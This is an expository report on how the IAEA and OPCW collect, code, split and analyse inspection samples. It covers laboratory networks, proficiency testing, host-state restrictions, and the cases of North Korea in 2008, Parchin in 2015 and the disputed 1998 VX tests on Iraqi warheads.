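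When results conflict with a state's declaration, the agency can order new measurements, take new samples at the site and ask the operator for information, according to Cooley and colleagues. The same steps are suitable when two laboratories' results conflict. The cheapest option is to check how each laboratory did on its recent control samples and send an archived cloth to a third laboratory. New samples from the site provide better evidence if the surface is still there, but the operator may have repainted the wall or removed the machine by then. In the programme's early days, the laboratories' specialists also met every year to review performance, which helps more with errors of method than with conflicting results from one cloth.

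### Whose laboratories they are

The Network of Analytical Laboratories consists of outside laboratories that work for the IAEA alongside its own. In August 2025 it had 26 qualified members, in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and at the European Commission. Not all of them handle swipes, because the network also analyses ordinary samples of nuclear material. Wagman counts 16 outside laboratories qualified for environmental samples. In early 1997 the specialised laboratories came from only four states.

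Outside laboratories analyse most swipe samples. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the IAEA's own laboratories at Seibersdorf can analyse at most 20% of the environmental samples. Inspectors now collect about 600 a year, twice as many as a decade earlier, but the network has hardly grown. The average sample takes a month longer to process than it did in 2019. A new laboratory usually needs two to five years to qualify for the network.

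Critics can object that most of these laboratories belong to a few states with similar interests. The published list largely supports the point about similar interests, since ten of the 13 countries on it are the United States and its allies in NATO or the Pacific, and none is in Africa or the Middle East. The list doesn't show how many laboratories each country has, so it can't settle whether two or three states own most of them. Member governments also help to pay for the work. According to the UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026), the laboratory has managed Britain's contribution to safeguards for the government since 2008. The UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024* puts that contribution at over £5 million in three years, for more than 35 tasks that included routine sample analysis.

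This pattern exists because few countries without a large nuclear industry have needed a laboratory that can measure a micrometre-sized particle of uranium. It does not show that anyone has falsified a result. Russia and China are both members, and either could embarrass the agency if its laboratory found nothing where Western ones kept finding enriched uranium. But this protection works only if the agency sends cloths from the same disputed site to both Western and non-Western laboratories. Its public reports do not reveal which laboratory analysed which sample, so an accused government has to trust the agency's choice.

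The code is meant to make that choice matter less, since an analyst who doesn't know where a cloth came from cannot favour or harm a particular state. This probably works for most samples, because many plants handle uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% and their cloths look much alike. The code protects least in the cases most likely to reach the Board, where a sample's contents or timing can suggest its origin. Before June 2025, Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that produced uranium enriched to 60%, so an analyst who found fresh particles of that grade could make a good guess. An uncommon proportion of uranium-236 might point to a known source of reactor fuel, and an analyst could almost identify a batch from its arrival two weeks after a much-reported inspection. Government laboratories that keep their own records of other countries' nuclear material would find guessing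 easier still.

Decoys could restore some of the uncertainty. If the IAEA regularly sent out control cloths spiked with 60% enriched uranium, an analyst who found such particles could not be sure that they came from Iran, and a false report might be caught because the cloth was a control. For an important sample, the agency can also keep some of the cloths at Seibersdorf, where the analysts work for the IAEA, and send the others to laboratories in rival countries. A dishonest laboratory could still miss particles on purpose and blame chance, which would be plausible given the 37% figure. Inventing particles would be riskier, because the laboratory would have to produce the measurements behind its report, and perhaps the particle itself.

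## How the OPCW splits samples between designated laboratories

The OPCW also relies on national laboratories. The treaty requires at least two to analyse each off-site sample, which guards against one that errs or lies. In practice the OPCW is stricter. *Advice on chemical weapons sample stability and storage* (Timperley, Forman and colleagues, 2018), a paper by the organisation's scientific advisers, explains that the laboratories are in different states and work without knowing each other's results. The OPCW accepts that a chemical was present only if both report it.

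### What the treaty requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part II* requires on-site analysis where possible, so sending samples abroad is meant to be the exception. Inspectors may use approved equipment they have brought, or ask the plant's staff to do the analysis in front of them. The host has a right to watch this analysis, but not analysis at a laboratory abroad.

On-site analysis can be limited because some companies insist that inspectors run their instrument in a "restricted" mode, which protects trade secrets. According to the OPCW laboratory's poster, inspectors then cannot compare their results with general chemical libraries and may be unable to identify everything in the sample.

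When samples go abroad, the Director-General must set strict handling rules, certify the laboratories, monitor their standards and choose which of them will work on the case. The treaty gives neither the accused state nor its accuser a say in that choice.

After an alleged attack, the host also no longer leads the collection of evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part XI*, inspectors may collect samples of any type and quantity they consider necessary, and the host helps under their supervision if they ask. Samples can include munition fragments, soil, snow, blood, urine and tissue. The host must also let inspectors take background samples from neighbouring areas. If no duplicate is possible, the host can ask for what remains after analysis. Some states nonetheless forbid samples to leave their territory.

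The report on an alleged attack must give the place and time of sampling, along with any impurities or other substances that might help identify where the weapon came from.

### A shipment from Singapore

In early 2003 the OPCW tested the whole off-site procedure with a real shipment, paid for by Britain. The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) follows the sample almost hour by hour. A laboratory in Singapore stood in for the inspected site and prepared an organic liquid containing a scheduled chemical, one that the Convention lists as a warfare agent or a substance used to make one.

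On 24 January the team leader asked the Director-General for permission to send the liquid abroad, then described its appearance over a secure phone line to the head of the OPCW's own laboratory, so staff in the Netherlands could start making vials that looked the same. The next day the team leader divided the liquid, sealed the vials and packed them in a transport container. No carrier was available to fly the container to the Netherlands, so it went by cargo plane to Luxembourg and then by road, with an OPCW escort. It reached the laboratory, then in Rijswijk, at half past midnight on 30 January.

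In the morning staff checked the seals and weights of five vials. They put two in a secure archive and made up three packages, one for each analysing laboratory. Each package held one vial of the Singapore liquid, one control sample containing a known scheduled chemical, and one "matrix blank", a similar liquid without any scheduled chemical. The three vials were indistinguishable. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), head of a designated laboratory in Türkiye, writes in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that the OPCW's laboratory gives the samples new codes before it distributes them.

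An analyst who finds a nerve agent therefore doesn't know whether it came from the site or from the OPCW. Outsiders who see one laboratory's results without the key to the codes can mistake a control substance for a finding, as Russia did in the Salisbury case.

Custody is vulnerable during repacking because the evidence, the control chemical and the people who know which vial is which are all in one building. For the exercise, the OPCW put tamper-indicating seals on the laboratory's windows and emergency exits, installed cameras and required two people to be present whenever anyone entered the archive. A confidentiality officer watched the repacking, as did the person leading the member states' talks on the procedure. Five days after the packages left, staff analysed a control and a blank again.

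The packages went to Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, Protechnik Laboratories in South Africa and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Bad weather held the package for Porton Down overnight at the port of Harwich, and the package for Livermore waited three days for airport clearance. Air regulations allow an individual pilot to refuse such cargo.

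All three laboratories identified the control chemical, reported nothing in the blank and found the same scheduled chemical in the Singapore liquid. One also reported a second scheduled chemical, which it had detected only after concentrating the liquid heavily. The OPCW would have to leave that chemical out, even if it was present, under the rule that both laboratories must confirm a finding. The OPCW recorded that all three laboratories met the 14-day limit for reports, although by its chronology two reports reached the Director-General 17 and 18 days after the samples arrived. Delivery time may account for the difference.

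The OPCW concluded from the exercise that it still had to sign secrecy agreements with the designated laboratories, and that the Rijswijk building would need guards around the clock whenever it held real evidence. Conditions were easier than in a real case because everyone knew it was an exercise, the "inspected site" wanted it to succeed, and no government had a reason to attack the result. The exercise is good evidence that the OPCW can move, disguise and compare samples, but not that the procedure would convince a hostile state.

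### How chemists identify an agent

The usual instrument combines gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. An analyst extracts the chemicals from the sample with a solvent and injects the extract into a long, narrow, heated tube. Compounds pass through the tube at different speeds, so they come out one after another. The mass spectrometer then uses a beam of electrons to break each compound's molecules into charged fragments, and measures the mass and abundance of the fragments. The resulting pattern is the compound's mass spectrum.

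The analyst compares the compound's spectrum, and the time it took to pass through the tube, with reference values in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. In 2018 the database held more than 6,000 mass spectra, about 5,200 standardised travel times and smaller collections for other techniques, according to Timperley and colleagues. A validation group of outside experts checks new entries before the Executive Council approves them, so the governments that judge a finding also approve the references behind it. The group's 62nd meeting, in September 2026, is listed in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of OPCW papers, *OPCW institutional documents*.

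A match with one spectrum isn't enough, because related compounds can break into similar pieces. The nerve agents sarin and soman share a prominent fragment. At least two different techniques must generally agree. One option is to charge the molecules more gently, which leaves more of them whole and shows their full mass, about 140 units for sarin and 182 for soman. Another is nuclear magnetic resonance, which uses a strong magnet and radio waves to show how the atoms are connected. Compounds that do not evaporate easily need liquid chromatography instead of gas chromatography. Bekiroğlu Ataş recommends using several spectrometric methods together.

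If no reference exists, the laboratory has to make the suspected compound itself and compare it with the sample. The proficiency tests check this ability, since they often include one or two chemicals that are missing from the databases. The ability matters most after an alleged attack, when the search is not limited to scheduled chemicals. The OPCW approved the first unscheduled chemicals for its database only in October 2017.

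Agreement between techniques makes a wrong identification unlikely. It doesn't help if the analyst used a dirty flask, because both techniques would then correctly identify the contaminant.

### How laboratories win and lose designation

Designation depends mainly on the proficiency tests. Participants now receive two sets of three samples, each set containing a spiked sample, a control and a blank, and have 15 days to report. This is closer to a real case than the early tests were, a change the OPCW recommended after the 2003 exercise. A laboratory gets an A if it identifies every added chemical with sufficient data, a B if it misses one, a C if it misses more than one but identifies more than half, and a D if it identifies fewer. It gets an F if it reports a chemical that isn't there or submits its report late.

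To analyse environmental samples, a laboratory must have an externally accredited quality system, have taken part in at least three of the last five OPCW tests, and have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. The OPCW tests laboratories separately for biomedical samples such as blood and urine, and its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) requires two As, or an A and a B, in the last two of those tests.

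The OPCW usually suspends a designated laboratory that does poorly in a proficiency test, and sends it no real samples during the suspension. In the biomedical scheme, a single C or two consecutive Bs leads to suspension. Timperley and colleagues write that a laboratory loses its designation if it reports a false positive. This harsher penalty makes sense because reporting a chemical that isn't there could lead to an accusation against an innocent state, while missing one may leave an attack unproven.

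The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), published in March, lists 29 laboratories in 24 states. Four are suspended, which leaves 25 that can receive authentic samples. The OPCW does not name the four there, but only four laboratories have recent grades below the standard, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The list had 26 laboratories in April 2023, one of them suspended, and 30 in August 2024 (OPCW, 2024). For biomedical samples, there were 18 designated laboratories in 14 states in August 2024. The OPCW is still developing its tests for toxins and reported in March on its second trial, which used ricin (OPCW, 2026).

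In the latest environmental test, whose results the OPCW (2026) also published in March, the 14 designated laboratories that took part earned 11 As and three Bs. The full group of 25 regular participants earned 12 As, eight Bs, three Cs and two Ds, with all the Cs and Ds going to laboratories that are not designated.

Most of the errors were also of a less worrying kind. The 25 laboratories each had seven chemicals to identify, and they failed in 28 of the 175 cases. In 23 of those, the laboratory named the right chemical but its data did not meet the standard of proof. In the other five, it did not report the chemical at all. No laboratory got an F, including a Hungarian military laboratory that named all seven chemicals but got credit for none.

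The biomedical results were better, apart from one serious failure. The samples in the test that the OPCW (2025) completed in August 2025 contained two nerve agents of the Novichok family and two of their breakdown products. Of 24 regular participants, 22 got an A and one got a B. A Moroccan police laboratory found none of the four chemicals and reported two that were not there. The laboratory was not on the 2024 list of designated laboratories.

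In 2016 the OPCW's scientific advisers wrote that designated laboratories' findings "will always be scientifically accurate", which is more than these results support. Designated laboratories have since received several Cs and at least one D in proficiency tests. The tests are useful because laboratories sometimes fail them, but a laboratory's work may get worse months before the next test reveals it.

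### Whose laboratories get the samples

Thirteen of the 24 states with environmental laboratories belong to NATO, and none is in Africa. Protechnik, the South African laboratory from the 2003 exercise, is no longer on the list. But China and Russia have two laboratories each, and Iran and Pakistan have one each. All six laboratories got an A in the latest environmental test. The Director-General could therefore send portions of a disputed sample to rival countries without lowering the technical standard.

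Laboratories from rival states also help to run the tests. For the biomedical test planned for February 2026, the OPCW (2025) assigned Porton Down in Britain to prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results.

The OPCW keeps secret which laboratories work on which case, but its published grades give a clue about which ones have handled real samples. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), staff assess how well a laboratory handled real samples and the control samples sent with them. If the work was good and at least as demanding as a proficiency test, they may award the laboratory an A in the next test. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2023) marks these awards with a footnote.

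If the mark means the same thing in the 2026 list, 12 laboratories in 12 states earned at least one A this way in the tests from 2023 to 2025. They include a Chinese military laboratory, which earned two, and Iran's laboratory. This suggests that the OPCW also sends real samples to laboratories outside the West. Neither Russian laboratory has the mark in either list. They may still have received samples, since the award is optional and a laboratory can take the ordinary test anyway. The grades also don't show which investigation the samples came from, so they can't be used to settle a dispute over a particular case.

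### What a second laboratory adds

A short calculation shows how much the two-laboratory rule helps and where it stops helping. Suppose inspectors take one soil sample at each of 10,000 innocent sites. In the 2025 biomedical test, one in 24 regular participants reported chemicals that were not in the samples. This example uses that rate, though it is probably too high for designated laboratories.

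If two laboratories each report a false positive in one sample out of 24, and their errors are independent, both will do so in one sample out of 576 (24 × 24). They will agree on a false result even less often, because they would also have to name the same wrong chemical. But if a dirty jar or trowel at one site in 100 contaminates the soil with a trace of agent before the team divides it, every competent laboratory will find the agent, because the samples from that site do contain it.

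Among the other 9,900 samples, one laboratory would wrongly report an agent in about 410, and two laboratories would both do so in about 17. With the 100 contaminated samples included, false findings total about 510 with one laboratory and 117 with two. A third laboratory would reduce the total only to about 101, and adding more could not bring it below 100. The figure of one site in 100 is invented, but a different figure would only change this minimum.

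The two laboratories' errors aren't always independent, either. If one error in ten had a cause that both laboratories shared, such as a wrong reference spectrum, the second laboratory would repeat about 41 of the 410 false findings, in addition to any it repeated by chance. Political pressure could also be a shared cause if both laboratories belonged to close allies.

Requiring two laboratories to agree makes it easier to miss a real agent. The 14 designated laboratories in the latest environmental test failed to document three chemicals out of a possible 98, or about 3%. If two laboratories each independently miss a chemical at that rate, the chance that at least one misses it is about 6%. The OPCW accepts a higher risk of leaving a real attack unconfirmed in return for a much lower risk of a false accusation.

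Only evidence from the site can reduce the 100 contaminated cases. The OPCW's matrix blank can't reduce them, because OPCW staff make it in the Netherlands and it never touches the trowel. An unused jar that inspectors open and close at the site could reveal contamination from their containers. Duplicate and background samples could detect some of the other cases.

### How samples decay

Even when a sample is divided perfectly, its portions do not stay identical. Warfare agents react with water and air at rates that depend on the agent, the material around it, the temperature and the container. Some agents last for decades. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) estimated that the original agents in samples the organisation had been receiving since 2013, and storing at room temperature or 4 °C, might disappear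 within weeks or months at worst, or survive for several years at best.

The breakdown products can still identify the agent. When sarin meets moisture, it first loses its fluorine and becomes isopropyl methylphosphonic acid. That acid then slowly loses its isopropyl group and becomes methylphosphonic acid. The bond between phosphorus and the methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, survives both steps.

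But the evidence becomes less specific with each step of the breakdown. The intermediate acid points to sarin, while several nerve agents can break down into methylphosphonic acid. Diisopropyl methylphosphonate, an impurity from manufacture, can help narrow the source to sarin. Sulfur mustard leaves thiodiglycol, which also has civilian uses, so a state could give an innocent explanation for finding it, but not for finding mustard itself.

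The board's main advice was to analyse samples as soon as possible. Where storage is unavoidable, it recommended different conditions for different materials:

| Material | Storage | Advised period |
|---|---|---|
| Soil, metal fragments, paint chips | Sealed glass or dense plastic at −18 °C | Up to 6 months |
| Swabs and wipes | Extract into solvent as soon as possible | Analyse within 1 month if not extracted |
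| Extracts in dichloromethane, a solvent | Glass at 4 °C, in the dark | Up to 1 year |
| Urine and blood plasma | Plastic at −80 °C | Up to several years |
| Pure sarin or VX | Glass at −18 °C, in the dark, under argon | 5 to 10 years |

Whole blood is an exception among the biomedical samples and should stay at 4 °C. The board also advised dividing large samples into small portions so that analysts do not have to thaw and refreeze the whole sample each time they need some.

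These differences matter when a state tests the portion it kept. Suppose the OPCW's laboratories found sarin in fresh soil, and a year later the state finds only methylphosphonic acid in soil that it left in a warm storeroom. The two results are compatible because sarin breaks down into that acid. If the state finds neither sarin nor any breakdown product where the OPCW's laboratories found plenty, decay is a poor explanation, and investigators should consider uneven mixing, a laboratory error or a switched jar. To tell these cases apart, they need to know at what temperature and for how long each side stored its portion, and who had access to it.

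## Host states that keep samples at home or take them themselves

Laboratories in different countries can check each other's work only if the host state lets the samples leave. Some governments refuse, and others insist that their own staff collect the samples. They often have a legitimate reason. A liquid sample from a chemical plant may reveal a catalyst or an unpatented step in a process, and a swipe from an army building may reveal what the army tests there.

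Analyzing samples on site limits what the host exposes, because the host can watch the work. It also shortens the chain of custody, since the sample may only have to travel from a reactor to a bench in the next room. But inspectors can then use only portable instruments or the plant's own. The OPCW's 2015 *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification as presented to SAB*, written by a group of scientific advisers, describes what a distant laboratory can add. With a high-resolution mass spectrometer, a chemist can work out the formula of a compound that isn't in any database. The laboratory can also search its stored data again later for a substance nobody suspected at the time. Such a search could help settle a dispute, but a company with trade secrets would fear it. In a review of the treaty's early years, the OPCW acknowledged that there were still no agreed rules for keeping samples sent abroad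 confidential, despite intense negotiation.

### The OPCW's field instrument

At chemical plants, inspectors use a portable gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for companies, puts the instrument's detection limit for scheduled chemicals at 1 to 10 parts per million. The instrument can show that a chemical is present but not how much. The team runs clean solvent and blank samples through it before the real sample, and a calibration mixture at the start and end of the day.

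In "blinded", or restricted, mode, the instrument hides most of the result from the inspectors. Its software separates the overlapping signals from a mixture into the spectra of single compounds and compares each one with the OPCW's database. It displays only targeted chemicals that match a spectrum by more than 80%. The inspectors can therefore check whether the plant has an undeclared ingredient for nerve agent without learning, for example, what a new pesticide contains.

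The software can miss a chemical that isn't in the database, which had mass spectra for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024, according to the OPCW (2025). The treaty's lists cover tens of thousands, though Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that nobody has ever made most of them. In open mode, an analyst would see an unexplained signal from a missing chemical and could ask the plant about it, but in blinded mode the screen wouldn't show the signal.

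The software can also mistake a harmless compound for a scheduled one. A leaked State Department cable, Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008), gives the OPCW's figures for the first 18 inspections with sampling at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, a category that includes weapons precursors with some commercial uses. The instrument reported matches in 11 of them. One inspection found an undeclared scheduled chemical, and the other ten had false positives. Inspectors resolved eight of those ten by comparing the spectra or the compounds' travel times more closely. For the other two they needed a larger commercial library. It then worked only in open mode, which shows inspectors more of the sample's contents, and the host states agreed to its use. The OPCW was working on a new blinded mode that could search the commercial library, so that the software could rule out a harmless compound without displaying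 the rest of the sample.

### The American ban on sending samples abroad

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Condition 18 required the President to certify that "no sample collected in the United States pursuant to the Convention" would go for analysis to "any laboratory outside the territory of the United States". Congress also wrote the ban into law in *22 USC 6724*, which also lets whoever is in charge of the inspected site decide who takes the sample.

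The US ban on samples leaving the country is meant to protect national security and companies' trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) says supporters of the treaty objected that the ban undermines confidence in inspections. It also warns that other countries could use the ban as an excuse for similar rules. At least one other state also forbids samples to leave its territory.

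The ban is hard to reconcile with the treaty's requirement for two laboratories. Until February 2003 the United States had only one designated laboratory, run by the Army at Edgewood in Maryland, so no American sample could have met both requirements. The OPCW then approved a second, at Livermore in California. Two American laboratories meet the treaty's minimum, but not the OPCW's practice of using laboratories in different states. If the OPCW suspended either one, samples from American plants could again not meet both requirements. In January 2015, eight of the OPCW's 21 designated laboratories were under suspension for poor test results.

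Both laboratories belong to the US government, so a suspicious government would have little reason to believe them if they reported finding no nerve agent at an American plant. Hardly anyone would doubt them if they did report one, because they would have no motive to invent it. The ban therefore most weakens the credibility of a result that clears the United States, which is the result an innocent host most needs others to accept.

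For years there were no real samples for the ban to stop, since designated laboratories first analysed any during the 2013 investigation in Syria, according to the OPCW's advisers. American officials also resisted sampling on site. After inspectors took and analysed a sample at an American plant in November 2007, the officials questioned why they had needed it and how widely they had searched. The United States argued that inspectors should give site-specific reasons for sampling and consider less intrusive methods first. The OPCW replied that the treaty obliges it to sample at every Schedule 2 inspection. The OPCW's reading is better, since under the treaty sampling "shall be undertaken", but practice has moved closer to the American position. The OPCW took no samples at industry inspections in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it inspected 42 Schedule 2 sites, but took samples in only six industry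 inspections of any kind.

### North Korea's refusal in 2008

In October 2008, the month of the leaked cable, the United States announced that North Korea had agreed to let inspectors take samples from its nuclear sites and carry them abroad. American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States. Any government reluctant to let its own samples leave could easily point to this contrast. The situations were very different, though, since North Korea had tested a nuclear device and other countries were paying it to disarm.

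In October 2007, at the six-party talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, North Korea agreed to disable its main plants at Yongbyon and declare all its nuclear activities. In return, it was to receive a million tons of heavy fuel oil or equivalent aid. In June 2008 it declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium. Crail (2008), in *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, compares this with an American estimate of up to 50 kilograms. The difference could be enough for one or two bombs.

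Inspectors could have used samples to test the declared figure. Neutrons from a running reactor change the trace elements in its graphite, so measuring those elements shows how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, said that sampling the key facilities, together with documents and interviews, would give "a high degree of confidence" in the total. North Korea had already handed over about 18,000 documents, but without samples the inspectors would be checking its declaration mainly against its own records. Portable equipment was a poor substitute, because the most revealing nuclear measurements need large laboratory instruments.

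The American envoy, Christopher Hill, visited Pyongyang at the start of October. The U.S. State Department (2008) listed "sampling and forensic activities" among the measures agreed there, and Washington took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November the North Korean foreign ministry said it had agreed only to site visits, checks of documents and interviews with technicians. Both accounts may have been partly true. Crail explains that the understanding had written and spoken parts, and that the ministry's statement dealt with the written one.

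In December the six governments tried to agree on written terms for sampling. China's drafts avoided the word "sampling" and referred instead to "scientific verification procedures" and "international standards", according to the Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling*. Hill said most delegations could work with the Chinese text, but North Korea would not. The meeting ended on 11 December without an agreement on verification.

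Washington said fuel shipments to North Korea would stop. It had little leverage left, because it had already delivered its own share, 200,000 tons, and China and Russia kept sending theirs. North Korea, complaining of late aid, had already cut the number of fuel rods it removed from its reactor from 30 a day to 15, and it now threatened to adjust the pace again if the aid stopped. It left the talks in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch.

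The last round failed over sampling, but that probably wasn't the only reason the talks collapsed. South Korea's foreign minister thought North Korea's refusal was a bargaining tactic, and Gary Samore, a former White House official, predicted that the North would allow sampling "if the price is right". North Korea could also argue that the other governments were asking for sampling too early, because the 2007 agreement did not require a verification protocol at that stage. Those governments might have avoided some of the dispute by settling who could take samples, and where the samples could go, before they began delivering fuel.

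### Parchin, 2015

Iran let samples from Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, leave the country but did not let inspectors collect them. The IAEA suspected that Iran had used a building there for tests relevant to nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) cites information from member states that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylinder in the building, designed to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Such a chamber would suit experiments in which explosives compress a dummy bomb core. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives.

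The IAEA first asked to visit the building in February 2012, and Iran did not give access until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images appeared to show Iran covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, replacing part of the roof and releasing large amounts of liquid. Iran also demolished five nearby structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

The sampling was part of an arrangement that accompanied the 2015 nuclear deal. Iranian staff wiped the surfaces while the IAEA monitored them with video and still cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015), Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of inspections, listed further safeguards, including satellite positioning to track the process, IAEA agreement on where staff took the samples, and a review by other specialists. The Times of Israel's *Iran* reports that Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, said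 no inspector had entered the site to take samples or supervise. His statement is compatible with remote monitoring. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano and Varjoranta then visited the building on 20 September and saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber.

Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, vouched for "the integrity of the sampling process and the authenticity of the samples". Varjoranta said the IAEA had let states' own nationals take samples more than 40 times before. Olli Heinonen, who had once held Varjoranta's post, replied that he knew of no other case where a country under investigation for possible weapons work had done so. Both statements can be true, but Heinonen's is the more relevant comparison. Three Republican members of the US Congress complained that Iran had been allowed to "self-inspect", but their complaint overlooks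 the IAEA's cameras and its laboratory work in Vienna.

The laboratories found no explosives, or ingredients for them, that would have indicated long-term storage. They did find two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but the IAEA considered these too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. It concluded that the samples and satellite images did not support Iran's account of the building. In June 2016, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that the particles were consistent with past weapons work, according to The Tower. Their view is plausible because natural uranium can substitute for weapons-grade metal in an explosive test, but two particles are not enough to establish it.

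Remote monitoring gives good evidence of where Iranian staff wiped but weaker evidence of how well they did it, because a camera does not record how hard someone presses a cloth. The detailed arrangement is confidential, so outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the cloths arrived in sealed bags from the IAEA's clean room. Iran's control of the swiping therefore weakens any result that helps Iran, such as the small number of uranium particles. It casts much less doubt on the failure to find traces of explosives, because such traces would have supported Iran's account and Iran had no reason to remove them. The refurbishment is a stronger reason to doubt that result, since new surfaces might carry no trace of chemicals stored there years before.

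The long delay probably weakened the evidence more than the choice of who took the swipe samples. The IAEA said that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there, and even an experienced inspector would have faced the same problem when swiping a new wall.

### What the limits cost and how to reduce the cost

A blinded instrument reduces confidence less than the other arrangements do, at least when inspectors are looking for chemicals in the database. To cover other chemicals, the instrument could record the complete data, which the two sides would keep under joint seal and open only if a dispute arose. This would give inspectors some of a distant laboratory's ability to re-examine a sample, without exposing trade secrets at every visit.

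When a state insists on using its own laboratories, the OPCW can send people and control samples to them. In the 2003 shipping exercise, an inspector from Zimbabwe checked the seals and weights when the package reached Livermore. With a real American sample, inspectors could also bring coded controls that looked the same. A laboratory that tried to hide a nerve agent by leaving it out of its results would then risk doing the same for a control, which would expose it. The American guide also reserves one of a sample's eight portions to be held jointly by inspectors and host officials. That portion could be tested again in a dispute, but present law allows this only in the United States.

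Where host staff take the swipes, inspectors could supply sealed cloths and choose the spots over live video, so that nobody could clean those spots in advance. The laboratory could then check whether each cloth carried the kind and amount of dust expected from the surface in the video. A nearly clean cloth from a dirty floor would suggest that someone had barely wiped the floor. These measures would make cheating harder, but they can't recover material that the host removed before the video began.

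An outright refusal, like North Korea's, hinders verification the most, because satellite images and interviews can reveal a great deal about a reactor but are a poor way to find 13 missing kilograms of plutonium.

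## Laboratories that disagreed about VX in Iraq, 1998

Sending samples abroad does not guarantee a clear answer. In 1998 the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) sent samples from destroyed Iraqi missile warheads to laboratories in the United States, France and Switzerland, and the results started an argument that no later inquiry has settled. The Security Council had created UNSCOM after the 1991 Gulf War to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles; the OPCW did not begin work until six years later. Economic sanctions were to remain until Iraq had disarmed.

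### What Iraq had declared

VX is a nerve agent, an oily liquid that evaporates slowly and poisons people mainly through the skin. About 10 to 15 milligrams can kill an adult. In 1991 Iraq admitted only to research on VX. Between 1995 and June 1996 it raised its declared production from 240 kilograms to 3.9 tonnes, according to UNSCOM (1998). It still maintained that its VX broke down too quickly to be useful. Iraq said it had never put VX into a weapon, apart from three bombs and a rocket filled for storage tests.

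In April 1997 UNSCOM took samples at the place where Iraq said it had dumped the VX. A US laboratory found breakdown products of VX in them, along with a stabiliser, which makes VX last longer. Iraq accepted these results because they supported its account of the dumping.

The following year UNSCOM turned to 45 "special" warheads for Al Hussein missiles, which had a range of about 600 kilometres. Iraq had blown them up in 1991 without inspectors present and buried the pieces. It said 25 had held biological agents and 20 a mixture of two alcohols, which would form sarin when combined with a second chemical. VX on any of them would mean Iraq had loaded it into a long-range weapon and that another of its declarations was false. It would also make any hidden stock of VX more worrying. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN commission that later replaced UNSCOM, cites an expert estimate that Iraq could have made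 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before 1991.

### Two rounds of sampling

In April and May 1998 UNSCOM took samples from 46 warhead fragments for the US Army laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The laboratory found traces of VX in 11 of them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gulf Widens Between Iraq & UN as VX Tests Suggest Iraqi Duplicity* (1998). As VX decays, it splits into a part containing phosphorus and a part containing sulfur. Croddy, in *Dusty Agents and the Iraqi Chemical Weapons Arsenal*, reports that the laboratory detected remains of both parts and VX's stabiliser. The stabiliser has other uses, but the combination is hard to explain without VX.

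The laboratory finished its report on 10 June. Thirteen days later the Washington Post published the findings, after an Iraqi exile group gave it a copy (Goshko 1998, *Iraqi Nerve Gas Tests Confirmed*). Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, called the evidence "utterly unambiguous". He agreed to Iraq's demand for tests in other countries, but said in advance that they could not invalidate the American result. Iraq had accepted the same laboratory's work the year before. *Iraq-UN Progress Threatened by Major New Allegation* (Disarmament Diplomacy 1998) reports that Iraq dismissed the new result as a political fabrication by American scientists.

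The second round did not re-examine the 46 original samples. A British minister told Parliament in July that the French and Swiss laboratories would test "fresh samples" (Hansard (1998)), and the American laboratory also received new ones. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) gives the results:

| Samples taken | Laboratory | Fragments | Nerve agent traces | Products of a decontaminant | Unidentified compounds |
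|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | United States | 46, from all 45 warheads | VX products in some samples | None | None |
| June–July | United States | 43, from the 20 "alcohol" warheads | None | In 5 samples | In many samples |
| June–July | France | 40 others, from the same 20 | One possible product, in 1 sample | Yes | In many samples |
| June–July | Switzerland | 40 others, from the same 20 | None | Yes | In many samples |

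The French laboratory had at first reported phosphorus compounds in two samples, but could not confirm them when it looked again. French experts noted that the one remaining trace might have come from a detergent, but their American colleagues knew of no commercial product that would leave it. UNMOVIC later raised the possibility that the trace came from a precursor, an ingredient for making nerve agent. A precursor would still have contradicted Iraq's declaration, but it would not have shown that the warhead had held VX.

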